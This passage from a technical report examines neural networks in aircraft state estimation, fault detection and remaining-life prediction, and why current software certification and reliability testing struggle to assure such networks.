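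A filter with a learned gain can lose some of its ability to detect faults, because the test for rejecting a reading needs the variances, and a network that outputs only a gain does not supply them. Later work has taken up this problem. *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (2026) cites a 2025 extension called Recursive KalmanNet that aims for consistent uncertainty estimates.

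Filters that adjust their noise settings in flight, with or without a network, can mask a sensor fault. A failing sensor produces large residuals. If the filter responds by raising its noise estimate for that sensor, it widens the band of acceptable readings and may accept the faulty ones.

Networks can also help when satellite signals disappear. An inertial navigation system calculates position by adding up measured accelerations and rotations, so small errors accumulate. While satellites are available, a filter can measure this drift, and a network can learn to predict it from the aircraft's motion. When the signals stop, the network's predictions replace the missing corrections. But they contain no new information about the aircraft's position, so they are accurate only if the inertial system keeps drifting as it did before.

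Magnetic navigation does supply new information. Rocks in the Earth's crust cause small local variations in the magnetic field, which a computer can match to a map. But the aircraft's own magnetism is often 10 to 100 times stronger than these variations. A standard formula with 18 coefficients removes most of it, but not the effects of changing electrical currents or moving parts. Hager and colleagues give what remains to a network with about five hidden neurons.

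They do not train this network beforehand. Its weights w join the list of quantities that the Kalman filter estimates, alongside the aircraft's position and the 18 coefficients. For the weights alone, with h(w) as the network's output and z as the value it should produce, the steps are:

1. Predict: w⁻ = w and P⁻ = P + Q. The filter expects the weights to stay the same, but allows for a little change.
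2. Compare: r = z − h(w⁻).
3. Correct: w = w⁻ + Kr, where the gain K depends on P⁻ and on how strongly each weight affects the output.

The variance P sets the speed of learning. It starts large, so the first readings change the weights a lot, and it shrinks as the weight estimates become more certain. The small Q prevents learning from stopping. In the full filter, a single magnetic reading updates the position, the coefficients and the weights together.

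Hager and colleagues replayed a recorded flight of 87 minutes. Inertial navigation alone was 422 metres off at the end. With magnetic corrections, the typical error over the flight was between 14 and 51 metres, depending on which of the four cabin magnetometers was used. The network's benefit was clearest with the noisiest magnetometer, where the typical error was 107 metres with the formula alone and 51 metres with the formula and network combined. An earlier method, which needed a calibration flight and 12 hours of training data, had errors of 18 to 37 metres with three of the magnetometers. The new method had errors of 14 to 42 metres with the same three and needed no preparation.

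They also tried starting with weights already learned, which reduced the 51 metres to 48. But those weights came from the same recorded flight, so the result is little evidence of how well weights learned one day would work the next.

A network that learns in flight raises problems that a frozen one doesn't. This one needs 50 to 100 kilometres to settle, and the filter rejects no outliers in the first ten minutes, so a bad reading then can alter the weights. Hager and colleagues suggest checking the position against another navigation system until the weights settle. They also scale the network's output by 400 nanotesla, a fraction of the aircraft's field, to keep its contribution small. But the weights change throughout the flight, and if they grow, the output can exceed 400 nanotesla because the final neuron has no limiting function. A fixed cap on the output would be a firmer safeguard.

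Adding neurons tended to improve the magnetic calibration but did not consistently improve the position estimate, so a developer who measured only the network's own error would choose the wrong network. Hager and colleagues suspect that a larger network starts to fit the magnetic signal from the rocks, so that the filter treats information about position as interference from the aircraft.

Aviation's acceptance of Kalman filters does not show that this system can be assured either. Engineers can examine an ordinary filter's model before take-off, but part of this system's model depends on the flight so far. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that a changing system is difficult to verify, and say that formal proofs of convergence remain a challenge.

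Their system has worked on recorded data but has not yet guided an aircraft. They point to recent field trials of another magnetic navigation system that starts without calibration, but its developers have not published the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it, if any, is a neural network. In 2021, Lerro and Battipede knew of no synthetic air data sensor certified for civil use. They wanted to install theirs in redundant form partly to start collecting the service history that such sensors lack.

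## How do learned systems detect and diagnose faults, and how well?

A residual shows that a reading is unusual, but a mechanic or a flight computer also needs a diagnosis, and sometimes an estimate of how long a part will last. Engineers train systems to provide these in four main ways, which differ in the examples they need and in how the systems behave when they meet a fault that was not in those examples.

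| Method | Learns from | Output | Response to a fault absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of normal behaviour | Healthy operation | Distance between a reading and its prediction | Can flag it, if the fault disturbs the relation the model learned |
| Autoencoder | Healthy operation | Error in reproducing its own input | Can flag it, unless it reproduces the faulty input well |
| Classifier | Labelled examples of each fault | One label from a fixed list | Gives it one of the known labels |
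| Remaining-life network | Histories that end in failure | Number of flights left | Gives a number anyway, which may be far too high |

### Models of normal behaviour

Healthy flights are plentiful, so a system can learn what an engine does when nothing is wrong and flag departures from that. To monitor exhaust temperature, for example, engineers would:

1. Train a network on healthy flights to predict the temperature from fuel flow, shaft speed, altitude and outside air temperature.
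2. Run it on other healthy flights and record the residuals.
3. Set a threshold that few healthy flights exceed, perhaps 1 in 1,000.
4. In service, raise an alarm when the residual passes the threshold, often only after several flights in a row.

Suppose the threshold is 13°C. If the network predicts 620°C and the sensor reads 640°C, the 20°C residual raises an alarm, even though 640°C would be normal at higher power. The cause could be a worn turbine, a clogged fuel nozzle or a bad temperature probe, and the residual alone doesn't distinguish them.

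A bad input can produce the same alarm. If the fuel flow sensor reads low, the network predicts too low a temperature, and a healthy engine looks hot. A flight in conditions unlike the training data can also produce the alarm, because the network's predictions are poor there.

Some systems learn which combinations of readings are common instead of making predictions. *A Deep Support Vector Data Description Method for Anomaly Detection in Helicopters* describes a network trained to place healthy recordings inside a sphere, and the system flags any recording that lands outside. On helicopter vibration data from Airbus, it reached an F1 score of 94%. F1 is a kind of average of the share of faults caught and the share of alarms that are right.

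### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Copying would be trivial if the network could pass every number straight through, so its designers put a narrow layer in the middle. The first half squeezes the input x into a few numbers, and the second half expands them into a reconstruction x̂. Training on healthy data reduces the error

e = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

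and the only way to make e small is to learn how healthy readings depend on one another.

Suppose two angle-of-attack vanes normally agree, and an autoencoder must compress their readings into a single number. It can learn to store the average and output it twice. Readings of 4.0° and 4.2° both become 4.1°, with a summed squared error of 0.02. If one vane jumps to 15° while the other stays at 4°, the network outputs 9.5° for both, and the error rises to 60.5. That would raise an alarm, even if the network had never been trained on examples of a faulty vane.

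If both vanes freeze at 4° while the true angle climbs to 12°, however, the network reproduces both readings with zero error. A third input, the pitch angle minus the flight path angle, would read 12° and expose the fault. The network would then store the average of the three inputs, about 6.7°, and the largest error, 5.3°, would fall on the only correct input. Reconstruction error is therefore more useful for detecting a fault than for identifying which input is faulty.

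If the middle layer is too wide, the network can copy faulty readings as faithfully as healthy ones. A layer that is too narrow makes the network reproduce healthy readings badly and raise false alarms. If faults are hidden in the training data, the network also learns to reproduce them as if they were normal.

### Classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled with the correct fault. For each new input it calculates a score z for every label on its list, then converts the scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

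pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The label with the highest p is the diagnosis. It identifies the part a mechanic should replace or the sensor a flight computer should reject, which neither of the previous methods does directly.

The values of p always add up to 1, so an ordinary classifier cannot output "none of these". With three labels and scores of 5, 1 and 0, it gives the first label a probability of about 98%, even if the aircraft has a fault that none of the labels covers. One of the labels is normally "healthy", so the classifier can also label a new fault "healthy" unless a separate monitor detects that the input is unfamiliar.

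Labelled faults are also scarce. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) explains that component faults are too rare to build up a large library. Nor could anyone say how large the library would need to be, because the same type of fault can produce different symptoms in different cases. Researchers often make up for the shortage by adding artificial faults to healthy recordings.

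### Sensor faults on several types of aircraft

In two studies of faulty flight sensors, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai turned the recordings into pictures so that they could reuse VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014. Each of 15 signals, including airspeed, angle of attack, accelerations and rotation rates, became a row of 31 grey squares, one for each second. A sudden offset in one sensor appears as a strip in its row. VGG16 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so the group repeated the small picture's contents to fill most of that space and padded the edges with zeros.

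Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented Imagefication*, tested whether a classifier would work on aircraft missing from its training data. They used six labels: healthy, a loss of 50% to 100% of the airspeed reading, and either an offset or extra noise of 5° to 10° in the angle of attack or the sideslip angle. The training data came from two simulators. One simulated take-offs and landings in a large cargo aircraft, and the other simulated cruising flight in a large airliner on autopilot. The test data came from four sources:

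- real take-offs and landings in a smaller airliner
- real flights in a fighter
- simulated cruising flight in a light twin-engine aircraft
- simulated manual flight in the large airliner

The network labelled 97.7% of the test data correctly, and 98.7% after Zhao and colleagues tuned it. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one aircraft's aerodynamics, because the fighter flew at angles of attack between 10° and 46°, while the training data never went above about 8°. But the fighter supplied only 30 of the 410 minutes of test data, so the network could have mislabelled nearly a fifth of the fighter's data and still scored 98.7% overall. Zhao and colleagues also used the test data to choose among seven ways of enlarging the pictures, which somewhat inflates the final score.

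Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors*, extended the list to nine faults by adding offsets and noise in the rotation and load-factor sensors. They reported 98.9% accuracy across four aircraft, with a trimmed-down network that runs in 26 milliseconds. Despite the higher score, this is a weaker test than the other. Each picture spans 30 seconds, but about 60,000 seconds of recordings yielded 111,965 pictures, or nearly two per second, so neighbouring pictures cover nearly the same stretch of flight. Li and colleagues divided the pictures into five equal parts and tested on each in turn, but they do not describe keeping each flight or aircraft within one part. If neighbouring pictures fell into both the training and test sets, the network was partly tested on stretches of flight it had been trained on. The paper is also an unfinished draft,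 with blanks where some accuracy figures belong, and its text contradicts its table on which way of enlarging the pictures worked best.

In both studies the faults were large and began suddenly, and the smallest angle error was 5°. Neither study tested a stuck vane or a slow drift, which can gradually pull a Kalman filter's estimates off with it. The results and the network are old, and a current network might well score higher, but a higher score on the same artificial faults would not show how well it detects those two faults.

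### Estimating remaining life

A remaining-life network learns from data on parts run until they failed. If an engine failed after its 90th flight, the data from flight 60 get the label 30, those from flight 61 get 29, and so on. The network learns to estimate the label from the sensor readings, often using many flights together. Before an engine begins to wear, its readings are much the same with 90 flights left as with 70, so researchers commonly cap the label at a maximum until wear begins.

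The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. It treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although an estimate that is 20 flights too high can lead to a failure in service and one that is 20 too low only wastes some of the part's life. Many studies therefore add a penalty that is larger for overestimates. With d as the estimated life minus the true life, a common version is exp(d/10) − 1 when the estimate is too high and exp(−d/13) − 1 when it is too low. The penalty is then 6.4 for an estimate 20 flights too high and 3.7 for one 20 too low.

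Airlines don't run engines to destruction, so most research uses simulated ones. In 2008 NASA released the C-MAPSS data, named after the engine simulator that produced them. The simplest of the four sets has 100 engines for training and 100 for testing, all in one flight condition and with wear in the high-pressure compressor. The hardest has six flight conditions and adds wear in the fan. Each flight provides a single snapshot of 21 sensors. The test histories stop some time before failure, which the model has to predict.

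The newer N-CMAPSS data simulate wear under flight conditions recorded on real aircraft and provide many readings per flight. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) uses 99 of the simulated engines, which last about 75 flights on average. The simulated faults affect the fan, two compressors and two turbines, separately or in combination. The paper also lists earlier results for predicting remaining life. Two convolutional networks, with about 1 million and 4 million weights, had errors of 12.5 and 6.2 flights, and one with only about 10,600 weights had an error of 8.2. The studies used different subsets and caps, so these figures don't rank the networks, but they show that an error of 6 to 12 flights is typical for engines that last about 75.

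Henry and colleagues tested how their interpretable model handled unfamiliar faults by withholding one set of engines at a time from training. Its error in predicted remaining life was mostly between 10 and 13 flights, but rose to 19.6 for engines in which only the fan wore out. The fan's wear barely showed in the averaged cruise readings, so the model kept predicting a long life as the engine approached failure. Even this fault was not wholly new to the model, because the training data still included engines in which the fan wore out along with everything else.

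Henry and colleagues explain that every engine in the simulated N-CMAPSS dataset runs to failure and has at least one part that is wearing out. The wear never stops or reverses, and no engine is repaired. In a real fleet, most records end with a part still working, because mechanics removed it on schedule or because it is still flying. Such a record gives only the part's minimum life. Repairs can also improve a real engine's readings, which never happens in the simulation. No simulated engine has thousands of flights left, so the data cannot be used to measure how often a model would wrongly flag such an engine as close to failure.

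Gros, Rolland and colleagues, writing about Airbus in *Condition Based Maintenance (CBM) in the Digital Transformation Stream*, explain that early detection only has to recognise a pattern that precedes failure, whereas predicting a part's remaining life requires an accurate measure of how damaged it is. Getting that measure often means adding sensors and running parts to failure in dedicated tests. They argue that attempting this for every part would make no sense, and that making a part more reliable is sometimes better.

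### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fault is present on 1 flight in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy flights. In a million flights it would do this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flights with the fault | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 healthy flights | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. In general, if p is the share of flights with the fault, d the share of faults the detector catches and f the share of healthy flights it flags, the chance that an alarm is right is

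dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Catching every fault would barely raise the share of alarms that are right, because nearly all the alarms come from healthy flights. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 healthy flight in 10,000, and for 90% to be right, only about 1 in 90,000.

Test scores don't show this because researchers include many faults in their test sets. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, only about a quarter of the test data were healthy, so an overall error of 1.3% could mean anything from no false alarms to false alarms on about 5% of the healthy data. The F1 score of 94% for helicopter vibration has the same problem. If half the recordings in a test were faulty, a detector that caught 94% of the faults and flagged 6% of the healthy recordings would get that score. If 1 flight in 10,000 had a fault, only about 1 in 640 of the same detector's alarms would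 be correct.

The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. A two-hour flight contains 240 separate 30-second windows. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of healthy windows at random, about 91% of healthy two-hour flights would have at least one false alarm. A system that checks 35 components once per flight, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, would flag about 30% of healthy flights.

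If the detector in the table had to flag three flights out of four before raising an alarm, random false alarms would fall from 1 in 100 to about 4 in a million. If a fault were present in 1 in 10,000 groups of four flights, about 96% of alarms would then be correct. Both figures depend on false flags being independent of one another. A loose sensor cable or an unusual but healthy gearbox will look odd on every flight, so waiting for more flights won't remove the false alarms it causes.

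### A trial on North Sea helicopters

In 2002, a metal-particle detector in the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter gave a warning. Mechanics removed the gearbox and found a large crack in one of its gears. The warning was lucky, because this type of crack doesn't normally shed metal. The helicopter's vibration monitoring system had raised no alert.

The CAA commissioned a learned system to do better, and GE Aviation built it for the Super Pumas of Bristow Helicopters. It analysed data on the ground and advised maintenance staff. It was not a neural network. It used Gaussian mixture models, which describe normal data as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

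p(x) = Σ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here x is a set of vibration measurements, usually eight, for one component. Each cluster k has a weight wₖ, a centre μₖ and a spread Σₖ. If p(x) is low, the combination of measurements is rare, even if each one looks ordinary by itself.

GE Aviation had to assume that its historical data contained undiscovered faults, which a plain mixture model would learn as normal. Its engineers therefore fitted more clusters than needed, ranked them by how well they represented gearboxes in general, and removed the least representative. The system raised an alert when three of the last four readings fell below a threshold. Most components had four models, some for checking the measurements and others for checking how they had changed.

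The first test was the gearbox with the cracked gear. None of its measurements stood out clearly from those of more than 100 other gearboxes, but the combination did, and one of the models flagged it about 40 flying hours before the gearbox was removed. The result is striking, but it comes from a single case. That case had also prompted the project, so the developers knew what their system had to find.

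Two trials in service followed. The older system compared each measurement with its own limits.

| | 2006 trial | 2008 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the older system | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the learned system | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Learned system with a stricter threshold | – | 587 |

Per flying hour, the learned system raised about 7% more alerts than the older one in the first trial and about 14% fewer in the second. The older system's 2008 figure is its raw count, before an optional new filter that would have reduced the number of alerts operators saw.

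Counts don't show which alerts were right, so GE Aviation described 15 example cases from each period. In the cases from the first period, the learned system found six apparent faults that the older one had missed, five in the monitoring equipment and one possible gearbox fault. The learned system missed damaged tail rotor bearings that the older one had caught, perhaps because data from similar damage had got into its training set. In the cases from the second period, it mostly agreed with the older system but often gave an earlier or clearer warning.

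The stricter threshold would have cut the alerts by more than 60% and kept 14 of the 15 cases in the second group. Those 14 include four cases with no known cause and one false or premature alert, so 14 of 15 is not a fault detection rate. The comparison also excludes any fault that the system missed at both settings.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Bristow never obtained a report on what the manufacturer found inside the parts Bristow removed. GE Aviation counted an alert as correct if the operator decided that the part needed work and the readings returned to normal afterwards. But each gearbox has its own normal pattern of vibration, so replacing a healthy one could also make an odd reading disappear. The trial therefore cannot establish what share of alerts were correct, which is the figure needed for the calculation above.

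False alarms in service were not random. A few aircraft produced most of the alerts, often because of persistent faults in sensors or wiring. When mechanics moved a faulty data-processing unit to another helicopter, the alerts moved with it.

The CAA judged the system effective and practical, and the offshore industry decided to adopt it for North Sea fleets with enough service life left. AgustaWestland licensed it for the AW139 helicopter, and Eurocopter began developing its own version. The CAA then published *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data*, which extends the method to the tail rotor, where the system had missed the bearing damage.

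### False alarms on the F-35

Conventional diagnostics can do much worse, as the F-35 fighter shows. Its diagnostic system relies mainly on built-in tests, which generate fault codes, and on ground software that matches the codes to likely causes. Official descriptions of the system do not mention a learned detector.

The requirement was at least 50 flight hours between false alarms, but production aircraft with the latest software averaged half an hour, according to official figures for the six months to April 2016. They had 19 false alarms for every valid maintenance event, so about 5% of alarms were right. The true share may have been lower, because false codes that supervisors recognised and cancelled weren't counted. The system detected 93% of the faults it was supposed to detect, against a requirement of 98%, and traced 42% of electronic faults to a single replaceable unit, against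 a requirement of 90%.

Maintainers had complained about false alarms earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* reports that Representative Michael Turner told a congressional hearing of an 80% false-positive rate, and that the Navy's acquisition chief acknowledged the problem. The figure presumably means that four alarms in five were false, not that the system flagged 80% of healthy flights. The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* says a later Pentagon test report noted a software patch that helped filter out false alarms.

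False alarms take time to check, and maintainers who see 19 of them for every real fault may also stop taking alarms seriously. This could happen even with a learned system that had an excellent test score.

### Advice or a replacement for inspection?

A ground-based detector would save airlines more if its alarms could replace scheduled inspections, an arrangement known as maintenance credit. Gros and colleagues report that aviation authorities are clearly reluctant to grant this credit, and that there is no agreed way to decide how rigorously developers must build the ground software.

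Scheduled inspections happen early enough that they almost never find damage, with a safety factor of at least two on the worst case. Condition-based maintenance instead aims for nearly every inspection to find a fault. When faults are rare, this requires a false-alarm rate far below those in most published tests. It also removes the early inspections that would have caught faults the monitoring system missed.

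Gros and colleagues propose that mechanics do the task after a set number of flights or hours, even if the system has not triggered it. The first limits would come from the existing inspection schedule, so an inspection would still take place if the detector missed a fault.

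## Why does ordinary software certification not fit a neural network?

Unlike the ground software in a maintenance system, airborne software has an agreed standard of rigour, DO-178C, which lists what developers must show at each assurance level. Its central idea is that developers specify what the software must do, then trace every part of the code to that specification. Nobody specifies what each weight in a neural network must do, so much of the standard cannot be applied to the network.

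### From a requirement to a line of code

A simplified stall warning illustrates the chain:

1. The system requirement is to warn the crew before the aircraft stalls.
2. A software requirement makes this exact: turn on the warning when the angle of attack has exceeded 14° for 0.4 seconds with the flaps up, or 11° with the flaps down.
3. The design turns this into steps. At 25 readings a second, the software counts consecutive readings above the limit and warns at the tenth.
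4. A programmer writes a few lines of code for each step.
5. Testers work from the requirements, not from the code. They try 13.9° and 14.1°, nine readings and ten, flaps up and flaps down.

Developers record the links between these stages in both directions, so they can check that every requirement has code and every line of code traces back to a requirement. Testers then measure how much of the code their tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If a branch that silences the warning below 60 knots never ran, either the testers forgot a case, someone left out a requirement, or the branch should not be there.

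At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by aircraft makers, their suppliers, the FAA and NASA, explains that traceable requirements and structural coverage together support the claim that the software does what its developers intended and nothing else.

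### Where the chain breaks

Lerro and Battipede's network could enter this process with a good requirement, such as an error below 1° throughout the flight envelope. Programmers could also trace its code, which only multiplies, adds and applies a curve. But they could not trace its 433 adjustable numbers in the same way. If one of them is −0.38, the only explanation is that training produced that value. Changing it would shift the output slightly in many flight conditions, so no single requirement accounts for it. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares DO-178C's objectives with the way developers build networks and concludes that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives.

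Structural coverage, by contrast, is far too easy to achieve. The code runs the same loop for every input, so one input exercises all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would ruin the network but leave the coverage at 100%. Counting neurons instead of lines doesn't help, because every neuron takes some part in every output, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In ordinary software, coverage can expose a branch that nobody asked for. It can't expose a region of inputs where a network's weights combine to give a bad answer, because that region has no separate code.

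*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to non-determinism, since a test shows little if the same input can give different outputs. This applies to language models that generate words partly at random, but not to a network whose weights are fixed after training.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to fit a neural network into DO-178C at level D. They treat training as part of system design and give the finished network to the programmers as a detailed design to implement. DO-178C has no objectives for detailed design at level D, so nobody has to trace the weights. The FAA has since agreed on a way to approve one level D network, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Their approach doesn't extend to level C and above, where reviewers must check the detailed design for accuracy and consistency, because they can't do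 that by reading 433 numbers. Loading the weights as a separate data file wouldn't avoid the problem, because DO-178C then requires verification of all the behaviour the file produces.

Much of the standard still applies. Dmitriev and colleagues found that planning, configuration control and quality assurance carry over to a network at any level. Ordinary methods can also verify the code that runs it. But developers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it for a small avionics processor, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this conversion can subtly change its behaviour. Programmers can show that their code matches the converted network, but someone must also show that the converted network still behaves like the trained one.

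### Behaviour nobody asked for

In April 2021, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which reviews the existing standards for software, hardware and systems and sets out what a new one would need. It concluded that the existing standards are not adequate for certifying artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems, as Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the concerns include specifications that consist of data, gaps in that data, outputs that people can't explain, and the difficulty of connecting a component with statistical errors to conventional systems. Luettig and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after also examining the safety-assessment standard.

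Another concern is unintended behaviour, a term with two meanings. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has used it for a network's output when the input lies outside the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the network must work. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, also includes bad outputs inside that domain, such as a wrong answer between two training examples or a large change in output after a small disturbance. The wider meaning is more useful for safety. Cofer gives the example of a Boeing collision-avoidance network that always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but in one case did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

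Engineers could recognise that failure because they knew what the network ought to do. They can likewise check an estimate of the angle of attack against the true value, which a reference vane can measure. A fault classifier is harder to check because its requirement consists partly of examples. No written rule specifies exactly which vibration patterns mean a worn bearing, so labelled recordings have to define them.

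Suppose most of the worn-bearing recordings came from one helicopter with a noisy data-processing unit. The network could learn to recognise the noise instead of the wear. It would classify every example correctly, and a reviewer could find nothing in the specification that it violated. The mistake would show only when someone fitted a noisy unit to a healthy helicopter, or a bearing wore out on a helicopter with a quiet unit. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) lists biased data, wrong labels and inadequate training among the causes of such behaviour, and concludes that developers cannot guarantee its absence. AVSI's study likewise concluded that a training set cannot adequately replace a specification, because it may not represent all the inputs the component will receive.

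### How long would testing take?

If nobody can read the network, the obvious alternative is to run it until everyone is satisfied. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To support a claim that the rate is below r with 95% confidence, T must be so long that a system failing at rate r would get through only 5% of the time:

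e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

| Claimed limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running non-stop | 1,000 systems running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure raises the total to about 4.7/r, provided nobody changes the system. If the developers retrain the network to correct the failure, the count starts again because the network is new.

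Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot practically show that ordinary software is reliable enough for life-critical use. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without a failure should give it an even chance of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify even odds on the next thousand, but very little confidence about the next million.

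Both calculations assume that the test hours resemble service. Three million hours of testing in still air would not show the synthetic sensor's error in rising air. The assumption is harder to meet for a fault detector, because nearly all flight hours pass without a fault and so cannot test whether the detector catches one. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 fault in 1,000 requires testing it on about 3,000 faults without a miss. The spiking fault behind Qantas flight 72 occurred three times in 128 million hours, so at that rate collecting 3,000 real cases would take 128 billion hours.

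Simulation could replace real flight hours only if the simulator supplied inputs as varied as those of 3 billion real hours, together with the right answer to each. Brandl's simulated G70 did not even reproduce the aircraft's fast pitching motion. Computing power is no longer the obstacle for a small network. Running Lerro and Battipede's network 25 times a second for 3 billion simulated hours takes about 10¹⁷ multiplications, which one modern graphics processor could finish within a day. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that the doubt is now whether the test equipment and its judgement of correct answers can be trusted.

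Redundancy doesn't avoid the testing problem either, because redundant programs may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per vote. If the errors are independent, two programs err together at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻², and ruling out rare joint errors takes as much testing as showing that a single program is that reliable. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs and found far more joint errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain this by noting that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Two networks trained on the same flights would also have the same gaps in their data, which is another reason they could fail together.

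### What generalisation bounds add

A network's error on its training examples is poor evidence, because training set out to reduce exactly that error. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much larger the average error can be on new data from the same source. EASA's guidance asks for such bounds, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. The simplest kind treats training as a choice from a list of N possible networks. With n independent examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

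true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose an output more than 1° off counts as an error. If each of the 433 numbers in Lerro and Battipede's network takes 32 bits, there are 2¹³⁸⁵⁶ possible networks, and ln N is about 9,600. With 100,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.22, so the theorem guarantees only that a network with no training errors will be wrong at most 22% of the time. Reducing this margin to 1% would take 48 million examples. VGG16, the image network that the Fudan group reused, has about 138 million weights. With 100,000 examples, its margin is 12,400 percentage points, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

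Tighter bounds exist, and some give meaningful limits on the error rates of real networks, but those limits are in percent, far above one in a million. Holding some data back from training and testing the network on it usually works better. If the network makes no errors on 100,000 independent held-back examples, the 3/n rule limits its error rate to 0.003%, however many weights it has. The theorem is mainly useful when there is no data to spare, or as a warning about large networks trained on little data. Both calculations require independent examples, and readings taken a fraction of a second apart are not independent, so an hour of flight supplies far fewer examples than readings.

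A tight bound could still mislead, because it limits only the average error. Suppose an aircraft spends one ten-thousandth of its flying time near the stall. A network that was wrong on every input near the stall and right everywhere else would have an average error rate of 0.01%. Developers can calculate a separate bound for that region, but they can use only examples from that region, which are the hardest for test pilots to collect. The theorem also assumes that the data seen in service come from the same source as the examples, and a new fault or a different climate can make that assumption false.

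### A 2026 proposal to certify by statistics

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate that needs no access to a network's weights. It has five steps:

1. A regulator fixes an acceptable failure probability δ and a range ε of disturbances, such as sensor noise or glare.
2. Testers take inputs that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies of each, within ε.
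3. For each copy, they record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong label.
4. If these scores follow a normal curve, possibly after rescaling, the testers calculate from the curve how often a wrong label would win.
5. They average the results over many inputs, add a margin for sampling error, and issue the certificate if the total is no more than δ.

The fourth step allows a small probability to be estimated without waiting for failures. But on a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a few thousand samples provide no data to check the fit. Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact counts on small collision-avoidance networks, in which the estimates were less than 1% off. That is accurate enough for measuring failure rates of several per cent, but a 1% error is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

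The fifth step gives back what the fourth saved. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which for a margin t and a 1% risk of being wrong requires

n = ln(100) / 2t²

inputs. They note that developers can work out n in advance for a limit of 10⁻⁹, but they don't give the figure. With t = 10⁻⁹ it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or about 73,000 years at a million inputs a second. Simply counting independent samples without a failure would need 4.6 billion.

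The method also leaves out important errors. Testers start from inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so the calculation excludes its ordinary mistakes, as well as inputs outside the chosen range. Levy and Perl's example, an automatic braking system for cars, compares a failure probability per input with a limit per hour. At 25 inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per input could mean 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The example describes the procedure and reports no measurements.

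The proposal is more useful with modest targets. Testing to a margin of 1 in 1,000 takes 2.3 million inputs, which is feasible, and would give fair evidence of how sensitive a network is to sensor noise. Requiring the regulator to state the acceptable rate before the test is also a good idea, regardless of the statistics.

### Conventional software has no measured failure rate either

Aviation certification does not verify that software meets a 10⁻⁹ threshold, although Levy and Perl take the figure from aviation as one that certification verifies. According to AVSI's study, safety assessments assume that software developed to the right level will not contribute a design error. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not give trustworthy results, as stated in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.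 A developer can therefore fairly question a requirement to run a network for 3 billion hours, since no flight control program has run that long.

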